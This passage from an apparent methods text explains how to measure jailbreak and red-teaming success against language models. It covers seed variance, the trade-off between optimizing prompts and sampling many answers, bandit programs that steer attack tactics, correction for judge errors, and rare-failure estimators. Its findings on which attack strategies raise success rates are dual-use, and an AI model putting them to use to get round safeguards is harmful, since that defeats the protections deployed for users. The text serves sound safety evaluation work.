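The difference between the two averages is about one standard error, so it's no evidence that either version is better. The difference also depends on one run. The detailed version had 16 alerts with seed 42 and averaged 1.75 over its other four runs, almost the same as the simpler version. A researcher who had used only seed 42 would have reported a large improvement.

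Several of the paper's other experiments used only seed 42. One found that rewarding the program for apparent attacks cut alerts from 16 to 1, but the 16 came from the luckiest of the five runs. Also, 70% to 90% of alerts were false alarms. Bhatt and colleagues found that the average stabilized after three or four seeds, but they checked only one order of the seeds and recommend that other testers measure the variation in their own setup. A tester who reports the average over several complete runs should calculate the standard error from the differences between runs, not from the thousands of attempts within them.

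### Improving an attack or sampling more answers

An attacker with limited computing power can use it to improve a message or to get more answers to the message it already has. The tester's choice changes the success rate. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for five attack methods on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

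Many published attacks use nearly all their computation to improve the prompt and then generate a single answer. In one of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, generating that answer took less than 0.01% of the computation. Depending on the method, one step of improvement took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The researchers ran each attack on 100 goals, saved the message from every step, and sampled many answers to each. They could then calculate the results of dividing the same computation differently. Sampling more answers raised the share of goals achieved by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation, or matched the original results with as little as a hundredth of it. Sampling 100 to 200 answers was the most efficient way to match the original results, and the most efficient number was higher when the attack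 aimed for greater harm. Sampling at the end of the attack or throughout it made little difference.

Most of the methods hardly improved their messages. When the researchers drew 50 answers at each step, only Greedy Coordinate Gradient and, to a lesser extent, PAIR did consistently better with later messages than with the first. Much of the other methods' published success may come from the number of chances they had.

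The number of answers can also reverse a comparison between targets. Against Greedy Coordinate Gradient, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B when each gave one answer, but less safe when each gave 50, because Gemma occasionally produced a very harmful one. So a tester who has fixed the attacker's computing budget should try several ways of dividing it and report the strongest. The judge needs to be very accurate, because wrongly flagging even 1% of harmless answers makes at least one false success almost certain among 500. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to avoid such mistakes and checked a subset of answers against human labels.

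### Letting results guide the attempts

A tester can also let a program divide the attempts among families as results come in. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each attack family corresponds to a machine, and the program has to balance using the family that has worked best so far against trying others that might work better.

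*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. For each attempt, the program assembles 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A small neural network predicts how likely each combination is to work and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from its predicted range and passes the combination with the highest score to the attacker model. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours promising combinations but sometimes tries uncertain ones. After the judge's verdict, the network updates its predictions.

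They compared two versions of the program with purely random combinations, using the same collection, attacker model and judge. The cautious version explored more, and the aggressive version concentrated on what had worked. Each made 10,000 attempts on each target:

| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
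| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The success rate against Llama-3-70B rose fivefold without any change to the target or the collection. Part of the increase came from reusing requests. The 876 successes from random combinations involved 864 different requests, while the aggressive version's 4,500 successes involved only 1,052. The aggressive version was better at finding successes, but its 45% success rate was measured on a mix of attacks that kept changing during the run.

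The measured success rates of individual families are also biased. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains why giving more attempts to families that have succeeded makes these rates too low on average. If a family is lucky at first, the program keeps trying it and its measured rate falls towards the true rate. If it is unlucky, the program drops it and the measured rate stays too low. For example, suppose a family works 20% of the time, and the program tries it a second time only if the first try succeeds. The measured rate is 0% with probability 0.80, 50% with probability 0.16 and 100% with probability 0.04, which averages 12%.

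Stopping early has the opposite effect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that if the true rate is p and the tester stops at the first success, the measured rate averages

p ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

If each run stops at its first success, a true rate of 5% gives an average measured rate of about 16%, because one run in 20 succeeds on the first try and records 100%. Picking the family with the highest measured rate also biases the result upwards. A program that shifts attempts towards families that have succeeded, stops early and reports its best family can end up with a rate that is too high or too low.

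Pooling many such runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because hard goals take more attempts. At the museum, each attempt has an 11.5% chance of getting a riddle answer and a 4.5% chance of getting the prize code. If the tester stops at the first success each time, a riddle answer takes about nine attempts on average and the code about 22. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 6.5%, but the average of the two goals' success rates is 8%.

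Counting goals instead of attempts avoids this. After training their aggressive program, Zymet and colleagues stopped updating it and tested it on 400 new goals, with up to 150 attempts at each. It achieved 93.4% of the goals against Llama-3-70B. Stopping at the first success does not affect this percentage, because further attempts could not change whether the program had achieved the goal.

To estimate the average rate from an adaptive run, the tester can record the probability with which the program chose each family at each step. Each success counts as the family's intended weight divided by that probability. If C has an intended weight of 2% and the program chose it with probability 60%, a success counts as 1/30. If A has a weight of 90% and the program chose it with probability 10%, a success counts as 9. Adding these values and dividing by the number of attempts gives an unbiased estimate,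 provided that every family with a nonzero weight had some chance of being chosen at every step. But a few successes that count as 9 can make the estimate very noisy. Many programs don't record the probabilities, and programs that always pick the family with the highest score don't use selection probabilities at all.

A simpler method is to reserve a fixed share of attempts for random draws with the intended weights and estimate the average only from those. If 200 of the 1,000 attempts on Model 1 are random, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all 1,000 are. The tester can also let the program search freely and then collect a fresh sample for the estimate.

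### The highest of many measured rates

A fresh sample also removes the upward bias in the highest of many measured rates. If 20 families all have a true rate of 5% and the tester makes 50 attempts with each, the highest measured rate averages about 11%.

To avoid this, the tester can split the sample, using 25 attempts per family to choose the family with the highest rate and that family's other 25 to estimate its rate. The second set played no part in the choice, so its result averages 5%. Using all 500 remaining attempts on the chosen family would be more efficient, reducing the standard error from 4.4 to 1.0 percentage points.

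The split sample gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen family's rate, but that family may not be the worst one. If one family has a true rate of 15%, the other 19 have 5%, and each gets 25 attempts in the first stage, the tester picks the worst family only about half the time. The second-stage estimate therefore averages about 10%, which is too low as an estimate of the worst-family rate. Keeping the three or four families with the highest first-stage rates makes it more likely that the worst one is included, but the tester then needs a third set of attempts to estimate the final choice's rate without bias.

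### Correcting for the judge's errors

All these calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. If the judge makes errors, the formula from the first section gives the expected measured ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true ASR and TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates.

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, but their expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. For the judge to be 80% accurate on both, it must have a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second, which means it flags a larger share of both successful and failed attacks on the second system.

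Solving the formula for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system this is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for the second it is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, so both are 50%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To find TPR and FPR, the tester has people label a sample of the target's replies and compares their labels with the judge's.

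The correction makes the estimate less precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(TPR − FPR)². For the museum's judge, where TPR − FPR is 0.85, the correction makes the standard error from sampling about 1.2 times as large. With a difference of 0.3, it would be more than three times as large. Errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR add further uncertainty. The labelled sample also needs enough real successes to estimate TPR. If 8% of attempts succeed, 300 random replies include only about 24. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labels between successes and failures that shortens the final interval.

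To save money, a tester might estimate the judge's error rates on one system and use them for another. In the example, applying the first system's rates to the second gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data, though the models were answering exam questions, not resisting attacks. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, using shared error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

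If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the measured difference between the systems is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference, so the judge makes the gap look smaller but can't reverse it. Chouldechova and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the rates are usually the same. In one study, two judges often marked a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense may also produce confused replies that judges mistake for successes. The paper therefore recommends reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

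This takes many labels. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 859 replies from 12 systems. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, and then one person labelled the rest. But the replies came from only 15 requests, so they are far from independent, and none came from two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. Three of the eight systems in the final results gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The researchers list judge errors as one possible reason.

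### Combining human and automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge without estimating TPR and FPR. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming, describes the basic version. The judge scores all N replies, and people also label a random sample of n of them. The estimate is

(average of the judge's N verdicts) + (average of human label minus judge's verdict over the n labelled replies).

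If the museum's judge flags 11.8% of 10,000 replies, and its flag rate is 3.8 percentage points higher than the human rate on 500 replies that humans also labelled, the corrected estimate is 8%. The variance of this estimate is approximately the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the human–judge differences divided by 500.

For the museum, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, only slightly lower than the 1.2 points from using the 500 human labels alone. The judge is wrong on 5.4% of replies, which is a lot when only 8% are real leaks. If its FPR were 1% instead of 5%, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. With the original judge and a factor of about 0.57, it would lower the standard error to 0.9 points. PPI++ also performed better than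 the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations, but it requires human labels for every system in a comparison.

Using several judges can reduce the error from relying on one. Messing had three judges score 141 replies from a safety benchmark and found that differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Scoring more replies would not have reduced that part. Using three judges with three prompt wordings each cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, but took nine verdicts per reply instead of one. Using five wordings and repeating every verdict eight times cut it by only another 5% and took 120 verdicts per reply. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges share, so human labels are still necessary.

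### Failures rarer than the judge's mistakes

Suppose that the chatbot leaks a secret in one conversation in 10,000, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of only 1%. The expected ASR is

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.0101,

about 100 times the true rate. In 100,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 1,009, of which nine would be real leaks. If the museum then fixed the chatbot so that it never leaked, the expected ASR would fall from 1.01% to 1.00%, a change that nobody would notice.

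The correction formula doesn't help, because it subtracts an FPR that the tester knows only approximately. Even if people labelled a million harmless replies, the standard error of the estimated FPR would be 0.0001, as large as the leak rate.

Having people read all 1,009 replies that the judge flags does work. It takes a few days and removes the false alarms. The tester then divides the nine confirmed leaks by the judge's TPR of 0.9 to estimate ten leaks in 100,000 conversations. The TPR has to come from a separate set of known leaks that resemble the real ones, since a random sample would contain almost no leaks. Even with 100,000 conversations, the estimate rests on only nine leaks, so its standard error is about a third of its value.

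## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Nine confirmed leaks in 100,000 conversations put the museum's leak rate near one in 10,000, give or take a third. A more precise figure takes more leaks. If each conversation leaks with probability p, then n independent conversations contain about np leaks, and the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself, is

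√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 leaks, or a million conversations. The museum has 20,000 conversations a year, so collecting that many would take 50 years. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the same precision requires about 100 billion draws for an event that happens once in a billion draws.

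Developers still mostly sample directly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives some examples. OpenAI ran a deception monitor over its o1 model's answers to about 100,000 prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, or around 170 answers, which is enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of 8%. Another study ran a version of o4-mini 2,800 times and found no instance of the behaviour it was looking for. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would also show no failures in 2,800 runs about three times in four.

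Rare-event methods save draws by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for having done so.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A leak rate of one in 10,000 can arise in different ways. One visitor message in 10,000 might always draw out the prize code while the others never do, or every message might have the same small chance of drawing it out because the chatbot picks its words partly at random.

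If one message causes all the leaks, resending any other message achieves nothing, but anyone who learns that message gets the code every time. The museum can fix this by blocking it. If instead every message has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the code, someone who sends the same message 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it, and the museum has to limit retries or change the chatbot.

The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the reference distribution of prompts, so it can be low because few prompts elicit the failure or because prompts elicit it only occasionally. Some rare-event methods fix the prompt and estimate its elicitation probability. Others draw prompts from a distribution and make the model choose the most likely token at every step, so that each prompt has only one response.

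Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not jailbreaks, yet they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The lower figure is too small to check by direct sampling, but sampling directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers in fewer tries. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe.

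### Importance sampling

Suppose the tester fixes one message and wants the chance μ that the reply leaks the code. Let p(x) be the probability that the chatbot gives reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if x leaks the code and 0 if it doesn't. Then

μ = Σ p(x) h(x),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Now suppose the tester has a second model that leaks more often and gives reply x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

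μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

This is an average over the second model's replies. So the tester can estimate it by drawing n replies from the second model, counting each leak as p(x)/q(x) and every other reply as 0, and dividing the total by n. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and call q the proposal distribution. A tester can correct the results of an adaptive run in the same way.

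The weight p(x)/q(x) is easy to calculate for language models whose token probabilities are visible. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the weight is a product of ratios. Small differences between the two models therefore compound over a long reply. If their probabilities differ by 2% in the same direction at each of 300 tokens, the weight is about 380 or 1/380, depending on the direction.

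In the ideal case, the second model makes every leaking reply more likely by the same factor. Suppose the chatbot leaks once in 10,000 replies and the second model leaks in 20% of them, which is 2,000 times as often. Every leak then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. In 1,000 draws the tester sees about 200 leaks, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the true rate. Only the number of leaks varies between runs, so the relative error is √(0.8/200), or about 6%. Direct sampling would need 2.5 million draws to match that error.

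Unequal weights reduce the saving. A formula from Yang and colleagues gives the squared relative error of n draws as

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the proposal's failure rate and D measures how unequal the failures' weights are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the ideal case D is 0. If D were 10, the same 1,000 draws would have a relative error of 23%. Pushing the proposal harder towards failure raises r, but it tends to raise D as well, because the proposal starts to repeat a few favourite failures.

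### When the weights go wrong

Suppose the code appears as digits in half of the chatbot's leaks and is hidden in a rhyme in the other half, so each kind of leak occurs five times in 100,000 replies. The second model leaks the code as digits in 20% of its replies but in a rhyme only once in 100,000. A leak in digits then has a weight of 0.00025, and a leak in rhyme has a weight of 5.

In 99 out of 100 runs of 1,000 draws, no rhyme appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. In the remaining run, a single rhyme adds 5/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 50 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but the relative error of a single run is about 500%, worse than the 316% from 1,000 direct draws.

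The tester will probably not notice. A typical run contains about 200 leaks with identical weights, so the calculated error is only 6%. A common check is the effective sample size of the failures, (Σw)²/Σw², which drops when a few weights dominate, but here it would equal the number of leaks, the best possible value. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure to tune their method but warn that it cannot detect failures that never appeared in the sample.

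If the second model never rhymes, the estimate settles at 0.00005 however many draws the tester makes. Importance sampling is unbiased only if the proposal gives some probability to every failure that the target can produce. The tester can guarantee this by taking a tenth of the draws from the chatbot and calculating the weights for the mixture, which also keeps every weight at or below 10. But a rhyme would then appear about once in 200,000 draws, so a run of 1,000 would still miss it.

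Both problems have occurred in practice. Reichherzer and colleagues estimated how often versions of the model Qwen3-8B write insecure code, and compared the estimates with failure counts from large direct samples. On one programming task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of that rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of it. The proposal's failures included none of the failing programs found by direct sampling, and an interval calculated from the proposal's sample cannot account for failures missing from it. On another task, one rare failure with a large weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the rate from direct sampling, though that rate was based on only five failures.

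### Why red-team results cannot be reweighted

A museum with thousands of logged attacks can't use the same method to turn them into a failure rate, because it would need p(x) and q(x) for every attack. For a message from a search program, q(x) is the probability that the whole search, including all its earlier results, edits and selections, would arrive at exactly that message, which nobody can calculate after the fact. For a message from a human contestant, it isn't even clear what the calculation would be.

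The reference probability p(x) is usually missing too, since no formula gives the chance that a visitor will type a given sentence. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of automated red teaming, that it finds where and how a model fails but no longer ties those failures to a probability.

The experiment by Perez and colleagues, in which a question-writing model learned to draw offensive replies, comes closer than most to allowing importance sampling. Language models wrote the questions both before and after training, so in principle the researchers could have weighted each question by its probability before training divided by its probability after. But training narrowed the range of questions so much that most of the questions that drew offensive replies before would probably have been very rare afterwards,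 and their weights would have been enormous.

A tester who wants to estimate a failure probability has to plan for it by choosing the reference distribution first, keeping the proposal fixed while collecting the final sample, and recording the probability of every draw.

### Harmful answers to 313 requests

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers. They used 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any jailbreak, and five open models with safety training. To have something to compare with, they first drew 10,000 answers to every request from every model:

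| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column may be too high, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Still, an ordinary test with one answer per request would miss most of this risk.

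Repeated sampling also reversed the ranking of two models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B with few answers per request, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers per request. Both rankings can be right, since they apply to attackers who make different numbers of attempts.

For the proposal, the researchers altered copies of each target to give harmful answers more often. Stronger alterations produced more failures but also made the weights more unequal, so they tried many strengths on a tenth of the requests and kept the copy whose answers best matched the target's harmful answers. They also blended the copies with the original model so that no answer became impossible.

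With 1,000 answers from the chosen copy, most estimates agreed with the direct counts from 10,000 answers. Overall, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. It also did at least as well as direct sampling at measuring flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, with a larger advantage for flattery, which was rarer.

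A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 2,500 times of the ideal case. For the rarest failures, agreement with the direct counts is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. The lowest nonzero rate that 10,000 answers can show is one in 10,000, and the 95% interval for a single failure runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the direct sample, so a request with a true rate of two in 100,000 could be included only if a chance failure made its rate look at least five times too high.

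The method needs the target's weights, so most outside testers of commercial models can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They also applied extreme-value theory to their estimates to forecast the worst risk among untested requests.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities, so it needs no second model. Engineers know one version as subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001.

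Suppose the museum worries about replies longer than 20,000 tokens, which cost money and tie up the chatbot. The tester draws 1,000 prompts from the reference distribution, and 100 of the replies exceed 500 tokens, so the chance of a reply exceeding 500 tokens is about 0.1.

The program then creates 900 new prompts by making small random changes to those 100. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the proportions of the reference distribution, and it always rejects a change if the new reply is under 500 tokens. The resulting 1,000 prompts are roughly a sample from the reference distribution, restricted to prompts with replies of at least 500 tokens.

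The longest tenth of these replies exceed 1,500 tokens, and the program repeats the process from there. In the next round the longest tenth exceed 5,000. Among the final 1,000 prompts, 250 have replies of more than 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.1³ × 0.25 = 0.00025,

or 2.5 in 10,000. The whole procedure takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 prompts. The same number of direct draws would be expected to contain fewer than one such reply.

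If all the prompts in each round were independent, the relative error would be about 17%. Direct sampling would need 133,000 prompts to achieve the same error. The real error is larger because each changed prompt resembles the one it came from.

Splitting works only if a graded score leads towards the failure. Reply length is a natural score for overlong replies, but a leaked code is all or nothing. The tester could score replies by how many digits they reveal. But if the chatbot reveals the whole code in response to one odd phrase and nothing in response to similar phrases, no series of small steps leads to the leak and the estimate will be too low.

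### RareTrap and its constructed prompts

Eshra and colleagues used splitting in RareTrap, a program from September 2026 that needs only a model's ordinary interface. Splitting is hard to apply to prompts because text has no obvious small steps. RareTrap therefore draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, and a fixed rule converts them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of another language model (the surrogate). A small change to the numbers tends to change only some of the tokens. The rule also gives every prompt a definite probability, though the prompts are unlikely to resemble what a user would type.

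The researchers tested ten open models for replies of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong replies only. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the prompts caused the failure, and RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations. In those tests it reported the share of failures among direct draws, without using splitting. The other 24 tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

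With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, the estimated share of prompts that caused overlong replies was 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, 1.3% for GPT-5.4, 0.13% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's rate was low partly because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. Among the prompts that passed, its rate was about 0.12%. GPT-5.4 and Claude also ran at different settings for how long they reason, so their rates are not fully comparable.

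Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which can greatly change the measured failure rate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts made from its own vocabulary, but to 0.93% of those made with Qwen3-0.6B. Each figure is correct for its own prompt distribution. The paper's results are, in its words, "not estimates of deployment prevalence", but they let a developer compare models on the same prompts or check whether a fix has worked. OpenAI's deployment simulation instead uses conversations like those in real use, but its estimates become less precise when failures are very rare.

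Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four setups, running RareTrap five times in each. In every setup, the average of the five runs fell inside the direct sample's 95% interval. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for failures much rarer than those in the comparison.

### From driving simulators to language models

Researchers borrowed rare-event methods for language models from engineering. The survey by Corso and colleagues covers both importance sampling and splitting for aircraft and self-driving cars. These methods need a probability model and a graded score. In a driving simulator, the model describes how other traffic behaves, and the score can be the distance to the nearest car. In 2019, Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image-recognition networks, for which a small change to an image is easy to define. For language models, there is no agreed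 distribution of prompts, and most failures have no natural score.

Wu and Hilton avoided this problem in 2024 by studying a much simpler event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes their setup, in which the input is a string of tokens drawn independently at random and the event is that the model's most likely next token is one particular token. The events of interest have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values by running over four billion random inputs through small models with one, two or four layers (current models have dozens).

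One proposed method is importance sampling over inputs. Another works with the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from an input. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that caused the event, so its estimate was zero. The activation method avoided zeros by recombining parts of different activations as if they were independent, but it tended to overestimate the probability.

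Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the same problem. Activations are continuous, so small steps are easy, and the gap between the target token's score and the best other token's score measures how close the event is. This method did better than the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A tester deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer that bias.

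Splitting in activation space draws activations from a simple distribution fitted to real ones, so some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

### Training a proposal without examples of failure

Iterative unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, retrains a copy of the model until the failure becomes common. It penalizes the copy for straying from the original model and adjusts the penalty according to how equal the importance weights are. The method doesn't need examples of the failure, which may be impossible to collect when the failure happens once in a billion answers. But it needs a training signal that points towards the failure and covers all the main ways it can happen.

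To check estimates this small, the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could calculate another way, such as a particular word appearing in a continuation of up to 50 tokens. At each step the model assigns that word a probability, even when it writes a different word. Adding up these probabilities, and stopping if the word appears, gives a precise reference value from ordinary continuations, even if none of them contains the word. The researchers tested 319 events, including combinations of words and a profanity score, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

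For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 draws for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Even including training, iterative unalignment used about 1/950 as much compute as direct sampling.

The saving disappears for more common events. One event required three words to appear in a given order and had a probability of 1.03 in 10,000, almost the same as the museum's leak rate. Including training, direct sampling took less than half as much compute as iterative unalignment for that event. For a similar event with a probability of 1.25 in a million, direct sampling took 35 times as much. The researchers trained a separate proposal for each event, so a tester with hundreds of prompts and goals would have to repeat the training many times.

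### Redirecting effort while the model writes

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no proposal distribution. They sample every token from the original model, but pause at intervals to group the partial answers by signals inside the model that help predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. They then copy partial answers in the sparse, promising groups and drop some from the crowded ones.

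Suppose the program has 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. It continues 500 copies drawn from those ten and 500 drawn from the other 990. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each of their copies gets 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If five of those copies end in failure and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. Poor groups only make it less precise. A tester can also reuse the same answers after changing the definition of failure, whereas a proposal aimed at the old definition might produce hardly any failures of the new kind. An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single run. If no promising answer survives the early pauses, the estimate will usually be zero.

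### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, uses saved versions of a model from before and after safety training. Their token probabilities define a series of models in which the failure becomes steadily more common. ALE measures the failure rate for one model in the series that fails often, then follows the trend back to the models of interest.

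The logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line. If 10% of answers fail at a point four steps away from the target model, and each step toward the target divides the rate by 5, the target's rate is 0.10/5⁴, or 1.6 in 10,000. If each step instead divides the rate by 6, the target's rate is about 0.8 in 10,000. A small error in the slope therefore changes the estimate more as the number of steps grows.

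ALE finds the slope from one measured point instead of the usual several, because the token probabilities of each failed answer show how quickly that answer becomes less likely along the series. It selects that point by comparing the models' probabilities, before anyone has labelled an answer.

ALE used about 1,000 labelled answers per measurement, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. All 41 estimates came from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. An importance-sampling estimate from the same labelled answers was usually more accurate than ALE's when the failures took only one form, but much less accurate when the proposal distribution missed some forms.

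### Access, assumptions and checks

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Main assumption | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with altered copies | Answers | Model weights | The copy produces every important kind of failure | 10,000 direct answers per request, five models |
| RareTrap | Prompts | Prompts and replies | A graded score leads to the failure | Direct sampling in four setups |
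| Activation-space splitting | Random inputs | Internal activations | A simple distribution describes the activations | Four billion direct draws, models with up to four layers |
| Iterative unalignment | Answers | Weights, and the means to retrain them | The training signal covers the whole failure | 319 events with known rates, two small models |
| Weighted ensembles | Answers | Internal signals during writing | Partial answers show where they are heading | Proof of unbiasedness, and experiments on safety-related tasks |
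| ALE | Answers | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Direct counts for 41 targets, one model |

For many testers, access to the model will determine which methods they can use. The model's developer could use any of the six in the table. If the museum rents its chatbot's model through an online service and sees only the replies, it can use only RareTrap, which needs a graded score, and a leaked code has no obvious one. The museum would probably do better to sample directly and accept a rough estimate.

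The table also shows how little evidence there is for the rarest harmful behaviour. Direct sampling can check an estimate only when failures are common enough to count, which is when the tester needs the estimate least. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate, but the presence of a word is a much simpler event than a dangerous answer. Before relying on a method for a rare failure, a tester can at least try it on a more common failure of the same kind.

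Comparing two methods with different assumptions can also reveal a bad estimate. On the coding task where reweighting gave 1.3% of the direct rate, ALE's extrapolation from the same answers gave 131%. Even without the direct count, a tester could have seen from this 100-fold gap that at least one estimate was wrong. Agreement is less informative. On another task, the extrapolation gave 12% of the direct rate and two reweighted estimates gave 4.1% and 5.5%, so all three were far too low.

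## Predicting success at larger attack budgets

A tester might make 100 tries at each goal, while an attacker with a script could make a million. If the tester knew each goal's success chance p, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ would give the chance of at least one success in any number of tries N. But 100 tries give a poor estimate of a small p, and how much further ASR@N can rise depends on the goals that never succeeded in the test.

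### Why the average success rate is not enough

Suppose that three chatbots each give in to one try in 11 on average. For the first, every goal has the same chance, 1/11. For the second, one goal in 11 succeeds every time and the others never do. For the third, the chances vary smoothly, with many hard goals and a few easy ones. The share of goals achieved then grows very differently:

| Chatbot | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
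|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every goal | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Chances vary smoothly | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| One goal in 11 always succeeds | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

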